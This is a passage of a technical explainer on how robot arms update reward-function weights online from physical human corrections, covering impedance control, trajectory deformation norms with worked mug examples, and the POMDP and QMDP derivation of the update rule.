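# How robots update a reward function online from physical corrections

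## What does a robot learn when someone pushes it in the middle of a task?

In learning from physical corrections, a robot arm revises its estimate of what a person wants when the person pushes, pulls or twists it while it works. A physical correction is a force that someone applies on purpose to change how the robot does its task. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method for doing this while the task is still running. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, gives a longer account with more simulations and a second user study.

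In the example both papers use, a robot arm is moving a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm carries the mug high above the table. The person sees that the mug would break if it slipped from there and pushes the arm down. The method addresses what the arm should do next, especially after the person lets go.

### How an ordinary arm responds

Impedance control is the most common way to run a robot arm near people. The controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along its planned path. When a person pushes the arm aside, the spring pulls back harder the further the arm gets from that point, and the damper keeps it from snapping back. This makes contact safer, and the resistance lets the person feel roughly where the planned path would take the arm.

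When the person lets go, the spring draws the mug back up to its old height, so the person has to push again or hold the arm down all the way to the table. Engineers have also tried having the arm respond to contact by stopping, going slack so that the person can move it by hand, or slowing its planned motion. Losey and colleagues reviewed these reactions and found that after each one the robot still carries on with its earlier plan. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, made the same point about shared control, in which person and robot steer together. The person changes the motion briefly, but the robot's long-term behaviour does not change.

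A robot arm that returns to its old path after every push is keeping its objective fixed. Its planner chose that path because it scored best on the objective, a measure of what makes a path good, and the pushes have not changed that measure. Bajcsy and colleagues argue that this wastes evidence. If the measure had been right, nobody would have needed to intervene, so a push is a reason to think the measure is wrong and a hint about what is wrong with it.

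### Features, weights and reward

To learn from the push, the robot needs a reward function it can adjust. The method builds this function from a few simple parts.

A trajectory, written ξ, is a list of waypoints, each giving the arm's configuration at one moment. A feature is a number the robot can compute at a waypoint, such as the mug's height above the table, its tilt, or its distance from the person's body. The sum of a feature over all the waypoints is its feature count, Φ(ξ).

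Driving offers a familiar case. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described each taxi route by 22 counts, among them the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Two drivers going between the same two places may choose differently because one of them hates left turns and the other hates motorways. Feature weights, written θ, express that difference. There is one weight per feature, positive if more of the feature is good and negative if more of it is bad, and its size sets how much the feature matters. The reward of a path is then a weighted sum:

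R(ξ; θ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θ_NΦ_N(ξ)

As an invented example, suppose the mug's path has five waypoints, the cabinet shelf is 6 decimetres above the table, and the last waypoint is on the table. The robot has two features: height, and steepness, which is the square of the change in height from one waypoint to the next. A designer who worried about clutter on the table gave height a weight of +1 and steepness a weight of −0.5. The best path under those weights stays high and comes down late. The second row of the table shows a path that the robot might infer after a push at the middle waypoint.

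| Path | Heights at the five waypoints (dm) | Height count | Steepness count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, ξ_R | 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 20 | 14 |
| After the push, ξ_H | 6, 5, 3, 2, 0 | 16 | 10 |

Under the robot's weights, the planned path has a reward of 20 − 7 = 13 and the pushed path 16 − 5 = 11, so the push lowers the reward. If the weight on height is changed from +1 to −1, the planned path has a reward of −27 and the pushed path −21, so the push raises it. A person who wants the mug low has weights closer to the second set. In this method, the robot learns by moving its estimate of the weights, θ̂, from the first set towards the second.

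Losey and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so that no feature dominates because of its units. They also use a feature for path length, which they call "velocity", and in their simulations they keep its weight fixed while the other weights change. Likewise, the weight on the steepness feature in the mug example stays fixed at −0.5.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or from its observed behaviour, as Arora and Doshi define it in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Planning does the reverse, working out what to do from a given reward. Ziebart and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. They looked for reward weights that made the drivers'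 actual routes probable, then predicted routes on trips they had held back. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. A reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a list of what to do in each situation, an advantage that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. However, many sets of weights fit the same behaviour. Setting every weight to zero fits any behaviour, because every path then scores the same.

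Most work of this kind starts from demonstrations. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) contrast demonstrations with corrections, using the example of a person who teaches a factory arm to attach a chair leg. In a demonstration, the arm is passive and the person guides it through the entire job. Later, the arm does the job on its own and puts the leg on at the wrong angle, so the person takes hold of the arm and corrects only that part of the motion. Mehta and Losey record the correction as a pair, made up of the person's version and the path the robot was following.

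The pairing matters because a correction is a comparison. The pushed path in the table is probably not what the person would have drawn if asked. Someone with a weight of −1 on height would do best with heights of 6, 3, 1, 0, 0, which bring the mug down much sooner. The push is evidence only that the person prefers 6, 5, 3, 2, 0 to what the arm was about to do. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) treats corrected behaviour as an acceptable recovery that the person prefers to the behaviour it replaces, but not necessarily the best one available.

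A correction is also weak evidence, because one movement of the arm changes several things at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture, and the person could have intended any of these changes. Similarly, the push in the mug example cut the height count from 20 to 16, but it also cut the steepness count from 14 to 10. Only the decision to hold the steepness weight fixed rules out the possibility that the person wanted a gentler descent and did not care about height.

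Although a correction gives the robot little information, it arrives early. Several earlier methods also learned from people's changes to a robot's path, but they applied what they learned the next time the robot did the task. Bajcsy and colleagues wanted the robot to do the rest of the current task correctly, while it was still carrying the mug.

### From push to new path

The method runs as a loop, many times over the course of one task. With the mug, a single pass goes like this:

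1. The arm senses the force. The person's hand adds a torque, u_H, at the arm's joints. If there is no push, the weights and the plan stay as they are.
2. The robot deforms its planned path. A fixed rule spreads the push from the waypoint where it happened to the waypoints on either side, which move by less, while the two ends stay put. The result is the intended trajectory ξ_H, a guess at the path the person would like.
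3. The robot computes the feature counts of both paths and subtracts. The height count has fallen by 4.
4. It shifts its weights in the direction of that difference. Less height on the intended path means a lower weight on height.
5. It replans, searching for the path that scores best under the new weights.
6. It tracks the new path compliantly, with the same spring-and-damper behaviour as before, so that the person can push again.

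The arm uses the deformed path from step 2 only as evidence about the weights. The planner in step 5 then produces the path the arm follows, which is why a push near the cabinet can change how the arm behaves near the table, well beyond the stretch the person touched. Without steps 2 to 5, only ordinary impedance control remains.

Bajcsy and colleagues first model the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's θ, and each push is an observation of it. An exact solution would define the ideal response to a push, but nobody can compute one for a real arm in the time available, so they derive the loop as an approximation.

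Whether a push raises or lowers a weight depends on whether θ·Φ is a reward or a cost. Throughout, θ·Φ is a reward, and the robot looks for the path that maximises it. Some papers instead minimise a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. Ziebart and colleagues describe the cost that drivers economise on as "a negative reward", and Bajcsy and colleagues derive their method for a reward but treat θ·Φ as a cost in their user study. If θ·Φ is a cost, a push that lowers the mug should raise the weight on height. Losey and colleagues write that the weights for "distance-to-table" go up when the person moves the coffee closer to the table. Their update rule gives the opposite result if the feature measures distance and θ·Φ is a reward. Their statement is correct if the feature measures closeness or if θ·Φ is a cost.

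### What the loop takes for granted

The loop treats every push as deliberate, so an elbow that knocks the arm in passing would shift the weights just as a hand would. The justification is that the full reward subtracts a penalty, λ‖u_H‖², for the person's effort, so a person who pushes presumably expects the motion to improve by enough to outweigh it. Losey and colleagues say that physical interactions are "often" intentional, which is a weaker claim than the loop relies on. They also accept that even deliberate pushes are imprecise, since a hand pressing the mug down may tilt it too. The loop learns nothing while nobody is pushing, and Wang's results suggest that this wastes useful information. In 876 corrections from 120 people, comparisons built only from the robot's behaviour before each intervention predicted corrections well.

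The loop also requires the right features in advance. Bajcsy and colleagues explicitly take the features as given, and in practice a designer supplies them. If the arm had no feature for height, a downward push could only change the weights on other features that changed with height. Mehta and Losey doubt that an arm new to the factory floor will have a feature for a chair's orientation. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that tracking uncertainty does not fix this, because such methods estimate which of the robot's hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is. Other preferences can't be learned from pushes because their features have the same value wherever the arm goes. One example, from Ngui and colleagues, is "Keep the cup away from the laptop",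 which concerns two objects on a table.

Finally, the person's preferences have to be a fixed weighting of those features. If height is a feature on its own, each extra decimetre counts equally whether the mug is full or empty. The weighted sum cannot express the preference of someone who minds height only when the mug is full, unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. Losey and colleagues allow that people differ, and that one person's objective can change from one task or day to the next, but their model keeps the weights θ constant during a task. The features also depend only on where the arm is at each waypoint, so the sum cannot represent a preference about timing, such as a pause before the mug touches the table. Both papers list timing preferences among the things that would need a different approach.

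## How does one push become a change to the whole path?

A push happens at one instant, as the arm passes one waypoint, so it gives no direct information about the others. Nobody would want the path produced by the simplest guess, which is to move only that waypoint. If the waypoints are 10 milliseconds apart and the guess lowers one of them by 8 centimetres, the mug has to drop at 8 metres per second and come back up just as fast.

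A path with such a spike would also be poor evidence about the reward. The height count would barely change, since only one waypoint out of hundreds is lower, but a feature for path length would jump. The robot could then infer that the person likes long, jagged motions. To avoid this, it needs a rule, called a trajectory deformation, that turns a push at one waypoint into a smooth change over many. The shape of the deformation depends on what the designer counts as a small change of path.

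### Paths that stretch

Roboticists have bent planned paths in real time since the early 1990s, mostly to get around obstacles. *Elastic Bands* (Quinlan and Khatib, 1993) treats a path as a stretched band with two artificial forces acting on each point. A contraction force pulls the point towards its two neighbours, which removes slack, and a repulsive force pushes it away from obstacles. When an obstacle moves, the band changes shape, so the robot doesn't have to rerun the slow planner that produced the original path. *Elastic Strips* (Brock and Khatib, 2002) does something similar for robots with many joints, using virtual springs between the robot's successive configurations. When an obstacle moves away, the springs pull the path back to its earlier shape.

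In both systems, neighbouring points on the path are coupled, so moving one point far also moves the next one. *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015) gives this kind of coupling a general mathematical form. It adapts a demonstrated path to a new start and goal by choosing, from all the paths with those end points, the one closest to the demonstration. A norm, which is a formula for the size of the difference between two paths, determines which path is closest. The paper shows that Dynamic Movement Primitives, a common way to store and replay demonstrated motions, solve this problem for one particular norm. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), trajectory optimisers such as CHOMP often use the same norm.

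Different norms adapt the same demonstration differently, and a robot can learn a norm from examples. *Movement Primitives in Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes tests by Dragan and colleagues on synthetic data and on a robot arm, in which a learned norm reproduced unseen demonstrations more accurately than the default. Choosing a norm therefore means making an assumption, which may be wrong, about how people want paths to change.

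### Deriving a deformation from a force

In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) worked out how a person's force should bend a planned path. They wanted the path to move with the push so that the person would not have to keep holding the arm against its spring. They were not trying to learn a reward. They derived the rule for a single coordinate, such as height. For a whole arm, the robot applies it separately to each coordinate of the hand's position and orientation.

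Suppose that the person is pushing with force f_h. The robot takes the next stretch of its planned path, lasting τ seconds, and represents it by N waypoints spaced δ seconds apart. Let γ be the list of planned heights in this window, γ̃ the deformed list, and V = γ̃ − γ the change. Everything after the window stays as planned, so the robot only has to choose V. It gives each candidate an energy and takes the candidate with the lowest:

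E(γ̃) = E(γ) − F·V + (1/2c) VᵀAV

The first term is the energy of the undeformed path, which is the same for every candidate. In the second term, F lists the person's force at each waypoint, so F·V is the work the force would do if the path moved by V. A path that moves in the direction of the person's push has lower energy.

The third term penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A matrix D takes third differences of V, each of which combines four successive values with weights 1, −3, 3 and −1. Setting A = DᵀD (Losey and O'Malley call this matrix R) makes VᵀAV the sum of the squared third differences. The positive constant c sets how much jerk is accepted for a given amount of work. Losey and O'Malley chose jerk because they wanted the deformation to feel natural, and a minimum-jerk model describes human reaching movements well. The penalty applies only to the jerk of the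 deformation, so a path that was already jerky stays jerky.

The robot can measure the force at this instant but not over the rest of the window. Losey and O'Malley assume that the force will stay the same, so every entry of F equals f_h. This is false for a short tap. They support the assumption with an experiment by Chipalkatty and colleagues, in which simple predictions of a person's future input worked better than more complex ones and people preferred them. Recalculating every δ seconds also limits the error. Once the person lets go, f_h is zero and the path stops deforming, but the changes already made stay in the plan until the arm has passed them.

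The assumption can also be understood by comparison with a planner like CHOMP, which improves a path by stepping downhill on a known cost function. In the energy above, the person's force replaces the downhill direction, so the person supplies the slope of a cost function that the robot never has to learn.

#### Keeping the felt force continuous

The spring and damper pull the arm with a force that depends on the planned position and velocity, so the person would feel a jolt if either jumped where the deformation begins or ends. Losey and O'Malley prevent this by requiring V and its rate of change to be zero at both ends of the window. This means the first two and last two waypoints stay fixed, because two neighbouring waypoints determine both a position and a velocity. They write this constraint as BV = 0, where B is a matrix that picks out those four entries of V.

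The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into two equations. With ν standing for the four multipliers, one per fixed waypoint, they are:

−F + (1/c)AV + Bᵀν = 0 and BV = 0

The first equation gives V = cA⁻¹(F − Bᵀν). Putting that into the second gives ν = (BA⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹BA⁻¹F. Substituting ν back, and writing **1** for a list of ones, gives the change:

V = cG f_h, where G = (I − A⁻¹Bᵀ(BA⁻¹Bᵀ)⁻¹B)A⁻¹**1**

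Because A is positive definite (it assigns a positive value to any non-zero change), this solution is the minimum. G depends only on the number of waypoints, so the robot can compute it once, before the task starts. With seven waypoints, for instance, G is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0). The push happens at the first waypoint, which does not move, and the biggest change comes halfway through the window. This is sensible for a controller, since the arm has already reached the first waypoint and can only change the path ahead.

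#### How far and how long

G gets larger as the waypoints get closer together, which would make the deformation depend on an arbitrary choice of spacing. Losey and O'Malley therefore rescale it to H = √N·G/‖G‖, whose entries have a root mean square of 1 for any N, and set c = μδ√N/‖G‖. This gives their final rule:

γ̃ = γ + μδH f_h

The designer chooses two numbers, μ and the window length τ. μ, in metres per newton-second, sets how far a push moves the planned path, so a light push reshapes the path when μ is large and hardly moves it when μ is near zero. τ sets how far ahead in time a push changes the path. In Losey and O'Malley's simulations, a person pushed with 1 newton for one second while the planned path followed a sine wave. The path bent smoothly during the push and rejoined the original τ seconds after the push ended. Changing the spacing δ changed only the resolution of the result.

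Lengthening the window also made the total deformation larger, because the push affected each waypoint for longer. Losey and O'Malley advise reducing μ whenever τ goes up. They also describe the total deformation as non-linear in μ, which is puzzling. Each update adds a change proportional to μ, so for a fixed history of force the total should also be proportional to μ. It may not be on real hardware, because a person pushes less hard once the path has begun to move.

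A designer cannot calculate a correct value for either parameter, so the recommended procedure is to start both near zero and raise them until the robot behaves as desired. The computation is light enough that the simulation ran ten times faster than real time on a laptop, even with 5,001 waypoints.

### Ten people and a wrist robot

Losey and O'Malley tested the rule on ten people using the OpenWrist, an exoskeleton built for wrist rehabilitation. Each person held its handle and steered a ring on a screen by bending the wrist forwards and backwards or from side to side. The robot's plan moved the ring around a circle in about 6.3 seconds, passing through two obstacles that it did not account for. The person had to steer the ring around each obstacle and then back onto the circle.

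Each person did the task with ordinary impedance control and with impedance control plus deformation, and the experimenters varied which came first. The spring and damper settings were the same for both. With each controller, people practised for 50 revolutions and then did 15 more, of which only the last 10 counted. The window was 1.25 seconds long. The table gives averages per revolution, with standard deviations across people.

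| Measure | Impedance control only | With deformation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque applied, summed over time (Nm·s) | 4.64 ± 0.43 | 2.25 ± 0.20 | < 0.001 |
| Share of time pushing with over 0.5 Nm | 57.9 ± 8.3% | 20.8 ± 5.0% | < 0.001 |
| Smoothness (closer to zero is smoother) | −2.91 ± 0.24 | −2.66 ± 0.11 | 0.027 |
| Tracking error away from obstacles (rad) | 0.016 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.015 | 0.073 |
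| Share of time touching an obstacle | 0.71 ± 1.17% | 1.41 ± 1.32% | 0.260 |

With deformation, people applied about half as much torque and spent about a third as much time pushing. Much of this is because the spring pulls less once the planned path has moved towards the person's hand. The motion was also smoother.

Both measures of accuracy were worse with deformation. Tracking error was about 70% higher, and the time in contact with obstacles doubled, although from a very low base. Losey and O'Malley conclude that deformation did not noticeably reduce accuracy, because neither difference was statistically significant, but ten people are too few to rule out a real loss. A loss in tracking accuracy is plausible, since a path that someone has pushed around an obstacle takes up to 1.25 seconds to return to the circle.

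The experiment also did not compare deformation with a softer spring, which might have saved some of the same effort, though with worse tracking. Informal comments from participants suggested to Losey and O'Malley that people may have preferred a stiffer spring when the arm's plan also moves, because the arm then yields through both the spring and the change of plan. Losey and O'Malley recommend using a stiffer spring in that case.

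### The rule used for reward learning

Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues needed a deformation for a different purpose, to get the intended trajectory ξ_H from the planned trajectory ξ_R. They used a simpler rule:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H has one entry per waypoint. The entry for the current waypoint is the person's push u_H, and the rest are zero. A is again a matrix that sets the penalty for changing the path, though it need no longer be the jerk matrix, and μ again scales the change.

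The rule comes from the same kind of trade-off as before. It gives the path ξ that minimises

(1/2μ)‖ξ − ξ_R‖²_A − U_H·(ξ − ξ_R)

where ‖v‖²_A is short for vᵀAv. The first part is the cost of departing from the plan, and the second is the work done by the push. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to ξ is zero, so (1/μ)A(ξ − ξ_R) = U_H. Multiplying both sides by μA⁻¹ gives the rule, and since A is positive definite there is only one minimum.

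Losey and colleagues also describe the result as the path closest to ξ_R that keeps the same endpoints and puts the pushed waypoint at its new position. The solution to that problem has the same shape, and the only difference is whether the designer specifies how hard the person pushed or how far the waypoint moved.

Unlike the wrist experiment's rule, this one applies the force at a single waypoint. The robot does not predict that the person will keep pushing, and the norm alone determines how the change spreads. The pushed waypoint also moves, whereas Losey and O'Malley held it fixed.

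There is also no window, so the whole path between start and goal can move, including waypoints the arm has already passed. The arm cannot go back and carry the mug lower, but the robot uses ξ_H only as evidence about the weights, not as a path to follow. For the same reason, ξ_H does not have to keep the force the person feels continuous, and only the start and goal positions need to stay fixed.

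The simpler rule also lacks the rescaling that made the earlier one independent of waypoint spacing. With the norm in the example below, halving the spacing between waypoints doubles the displacement that a given push produces at a given place. A designer who changes the spacing therefore has to change μ or rescale the norm.

On a real arm, u_H is a set of joint torques and each waypoint is a set of joint angles. The rule spreads the torque at each joint along that joint's sequence of angles, so the changes are smooth in joint space, but the hand does not necessarily move in the direction of the push. A push straight down on the mug produces torques at several joints, and turning each joint in proportion to its torque will generally lower the hand but also move it sideways a little or tilt it. Some of the unintended change in a correction can therefore come from the rule, even if the person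 pushes perfectly.

### The mug path under different norms

The mug's path is small enough to solve by hand. In the earlier table, the push lowered the three middle waypoints by 1, 2 and 1 decimetres. Those figures follow the reward-learning rule, with a push at the middle waypoint and what Losey and colleagues call a velocity norm. A more detailed version has five free waypoints between the fixed start and goal, and the person pushes down at waypoint 2 with μu = 0.06 metres, where u is the size of the push.

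For the velocity norm, A has 2 on its diagonal, −1 on either side of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cost vᵀAv is then the sum of the squared differences between the offsets of neighbouring waypoints, counting the two fixed ends as zero. It measures how much the velocity along the path has changed. Writing v₁ to v₅ for the downward offsets in centimetres, the condition Av = μU_H becomes five equations:

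2v₁ − v₂ = 0

−v₁ + 2v₂ − v₃ = 6

−v₂ + 2v₃ − v₄ = 0

−v₃ + 2v₄ − v₅ = 0

−v₄ + 2v₅ = 0

Every equation except the second sets a waypoint's offset to the average of its neighbours' offsets, so the offsets lie on a straight line on each side of the push. The solution is 4, 8, 6, 4 and 2 centimetres. A string fixed at both ends takes the same shape when someone pulls it aside at one point.

With the Euclidean norm, for which A is the identity matrix, the change is a spike again. This norm adds up the squared offset of each waypoint, so moving a neighbour along with the pushed waypoint only increases the total. Moving waypoint 2 alone by 8 centimetres gives a total of 64, and the spread-out change gives 136. Under the velocity norm, the spike gives 128 and the spread-out change only 48.

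Squaring the velocity matrix gives an acceleration norm. The ends are pinned, so their positions stay fixed but the path can leave them at a new angle. This norm penalizes bending, so it heavily penalizes the corner that the velocity norm leaves at the pushed waypoint. The offsets are now in the ratio 2.22 : 3.78 : 4.00 : 3.22 : 1.78. The same μ would lower waypoint 2 by almost 23 centimetres, so the last row of the table uses a smaller μ that brings its offset back to 8 centimetres.

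| Norm | Waypoint 1 | Waypoint 2 (pushed) | Waypoint 3 | Waypoint 4 | Waypoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Acceleration, smaller μ | 4.7 | 8 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

*Downward offsets in centimetres.*

With the acceleration norm, the path drops furthest at waypoint 3, which the person did not push. A thin strip of wood resting on two supports bends the same way when pressed off-centre, with its lowest point between the finger and the middle. For the same movement at the pushed waypoint, the five offsets add up to about 32 centimetres under the acceleration norm and 24 under the velocity norm. The robot would therefore infer that the person wanted a third more lowering under the acceleration norm.

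In the two papers that introduced the learning method, Bajcsy and colleagues report using a norm based on acceleration, while Losey and colleagues report using the velocity norm. Both papers describe the same first user study, so it is unclear which norm the arm used in it. Bajcsy and colleagues left learning the norm to future work, and Losey and colleagues note that other norms are possible. Neither norm came from measurements of how people would want a path to change after a push.

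The effect of a push also depends on where it happens. With the velocity norm, the push in the example would move waypoint 1 by 5 centimetres if applied there, waypoint 2 by 8, waypoint 3 by 9, waypoint 4 by 8 and waypoint 5 by 5. The path moves less near its ends because they are fixed. A person who pushes just as hard near the goal as in the middle therefore appears to be asking for a smaller change.

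### Timing, obstacles and accidental contact

A deformation moves waypoints but keeps the time attached to each one. The arm can go faster or slower over part of the path, but it still reaches the goal at the original time. Losey and O'Malley assume that the overall timing is right, and they list this as a limitation. If someone holds the arm back because the whole task is going too fast, the path changes shape but takes just as long.

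A smooth deformation can still bend a joint past its limit or send the mug through the table. Elastic bands avoid collisions by building the path from overlapping regions of free space, which Quinlan and Khatib call bubbles. Losey and O'Malley's rule has no such safeguard. They suggest adding constraints to the optimisation or, more simply, rejecting any deformation that breaks a limit and keeping the previous path. Checking for collisions takes time, so the robot may deform its path less often. Rejection also means that if a push would take the mug slightly too low, the planned path does not change at all, even though a smaller deformation would have been safe.

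The published reward-learning algorithm does not check the deformed path before comparing its features. If waypoint 5 is 1 centimetre above the table, the example push moves it to 1 centimetre below the surface. The arm never follows that path, but the robot would still learn from its feature counts, even though nobody could have wanted that motion.

Under both rules, accidental contact bends the path just as a deliberate push does. To limit this in the wrist experiment, Losey and O'Malley smoothed the force signal with a low-pass filter and ignored forces below a minimum. Other researchers also require the force to last for a set time. Strength and duration only roughly indicate whether contact is deliberate, so a hard knock can get through these filters while a light, deliberate touch may not. In Losey and O'Malley's controller, the effect of a knock is gone within τ seconds of the contact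 ending, but if the robot has used the knock to change a reward weight, the effect lasts until another correction undoes it.

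## How does the changed path become new feature weights?

After a push, the robot has two paths to compare: the one it planned and the deformed one it takes the person to prefer. It learns by adding a multiple of the difference between their feature counts to its weights:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The designer chooses the step size α, which is a positive number. Almost the same rule was already used for web search and route planning. Bajcsy and colleagues instead derived theirs by simplifying a decision problem, and each simplification adds an assumption.

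### The ideal response to a push

The method uses a partially observable Markov decision process whose state combines x, the positions and velocities of the robot's joints, with θ, the feature weights. The robot knows x but not θ. At each time step the robot applies torques u_R, the person may add torques u_H, and the sum moves the arm. The reward for that step is θ·φ(x) − λ‖u_H‖², where φ(x) lists the feature values at the current state and λ sets how heavily the person's effort is penalized.

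Since the robot cannot observe θ, it holds a belief b(θ), which gives a probability to every possible set of weights. A push changes the belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) · b(θ)

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.1 that the person wants the mug low and 0.9 that the person doesn't care. A downward push makes the two equally probable if it is nine times as likely from someone who wants the mug low as from someone who doesn't care.

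The factor P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) is the observation model, which gives the probability of each push from a person with weights θ. If pushes were random disturbances, this probability would be the same for every θ and the belief would never change. Bajcsy and colleagues instead assume that people push in ways that tend to raise the reward:

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

Q is the total reward from now to the end of the task if both torques act at this step and the robot then behaves optimally for θ. A push with a Q-value 2 higher is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so helpful pushes are more likely than unhelpful ones, which remain possible. The exponential form comes from the maximum entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi drivers, and from similar models in cognitive science.

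Because this definition of Q assumes the robot will behave optimally from the next step onwards, a push is valuable only for its effect on the arm at this step, so the person in the model has no reason to push in order to teach. Losey and colleagues note that the most general formulation is a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, whose solution gives the best behaviour for both the person and the robot. In such a game, a person could push harder than the immediate correction requires to make a preference clear.

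Solving the decision process means finding the best torque for every combination of state and belief. For an arm with seven joints and two features, the state has seven positions, seven velocities and two weights, or 16 dimensions in all. The belief is even harder to handle because it is a function over all possible weights, so it has infinitely many dimensions. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, call such problems highly intractable in general, partly because the optimal policy may be infinitely large. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) still says that values are hard to estimate when the state is continuous because the belief is infinite-dimensional.

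A robot that learns during a push needs a solution within milliseconds or seconds. Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within one second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. One of these solvers, from *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), also needs an explicit formula for the probability of each observation. When the observations are pushes, that formula contains Q, so evaluating it for one candidate θ requires first solving a planning problem for that θ.

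Bajcsy and colleagues used the formulation to compare ways of reacting to a push by a single criterion. They never intended to run a standard solver on it.

### Acting as if the answer were about to arrive

The QMDP approximation, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced, makes the problem easier by assuming that the robot will know θ at the next time step. The value of a torque under a belief is then the average of its values under each possible θ:

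Q(x, u_R, b) = ∫ b(θ) Q(x, u_R; θ) dθ

This separates estimation from control. The robot updates its belief whenever a person pushes it, and it chooses its torques using its current belief. But because it expects to know θ in a moment, it has no reason to spend effort finding it out, so it will never carry the mug a little closer to the laptop than usual to see whether the person objects. It also plans without expecting any more pushes, which Losey and colleagues consider desirable because a robot should not count on a person to move it.

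*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) uses the same approximation for robots that help a user steer towards a goal the robot has to guess. It argues that the user's constant input gives the robot information without the robot having to seek it, and that users would probably find repeated questions frustrating. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) adds that the approximation performs poorly when a robot does need to gather information. In a driving test in the 2017 paper on online algorithms, the new solver, which can choose otherwise undesirable actions to gain information, lost to an older one because enough information arrived passively.

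The justification is weaker for physical corrections, because a person who steers an arm by remote control gives input continuously, whereas a person next to a working robot pushes only when something is wrong. If low paths are also far from the laptop, the robot may never learn from pushes which of the two the person cares about, and a QMDP robot will not try a path that changes one without the other. Bajcsy and colleagues accept that with more features the robot will probably have to gather information actively.

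### One estimate and whole paths

The QMDP is still too slow for a real arm because the weights are continuous, there may be many of them, and the observation model does not give the belief a simple shape such as a Gaussian. The robot therefore keeps only the MAP estimate θ̂, the single most probable set of weights, and discards the rest of the belief, including how uncertain it was. A belief split 55 to 45 between "wants the mug low" and "doesn't care" gives the same estimate as one split 99 to 1.

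The remaining obstacle is Q, because finding it for a new θ means solving a planning problem. The robot avoids this by working with whole paths. For control, it plans one path that is best under θ̂ and tracks it. For estimation, it uses the deformation rule to turn the push into an intended trajectory ξ_H, then evaluates that path's reward, θ·Φ(ξ_H). This takes one multiplication per feature, because the feature counts don't depend on θ.

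The simplification also changes how the robot interprets a push. In the original model, a downward push is good because it lowers the arm slightly at that instant. In the simplified model, the push is a request for a different path, and the robot assumes the person meant to lower every waypoint that the deformation moves. If someone wants the mug to dip under a lamp and come straight back up, the robot infers that they want a lower path in general.

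Losey and colleagues measured the effect of the last two simplifications in a simulation small enough to solve the full QMDP. A point robot carried a cup across a plane, and the weight on staying near the table was either 0 or 1. The QMDP robot initially gave the value 1 a probability of 0.1. Normalised regret measures how much reward the robot lost compared with the person's preferred behaviour. When the simulated person pushed according to the exp(Q) model, normalised regret was 0.55 for the QMDP and 0.62 for the simplified method. Losey and colleagues call this difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and ordinary impedance control.

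The comparison does not measure how much the QMDP assumption harms performance, since both robots made it. It also favoured the simplified method, because Losey and colleagues picked the step size so that the method's first estimate would match the QMDP's first belief. A designer working with a real arm could not pick the step size this way, because they would have no QMDP solution to match.

### Deriving the update

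The observation model for whole paths has the same exponential form as the one for single pushes:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / Z(θ)

A path is more probable if it has a high reward for the person and stays close to the robot's plan. The distance penalty approximates the effort penalty λ‖u_H‖², since the deformation rule makes the change in path proportional to the push. The approximation is rough because the ratio between them depends on where the person pushes. Under the velocity norm in the mug example, the same push produces a distance penalty about three times as large at waypoint 3 as at waypoint 1.

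The normaliser Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1:

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ

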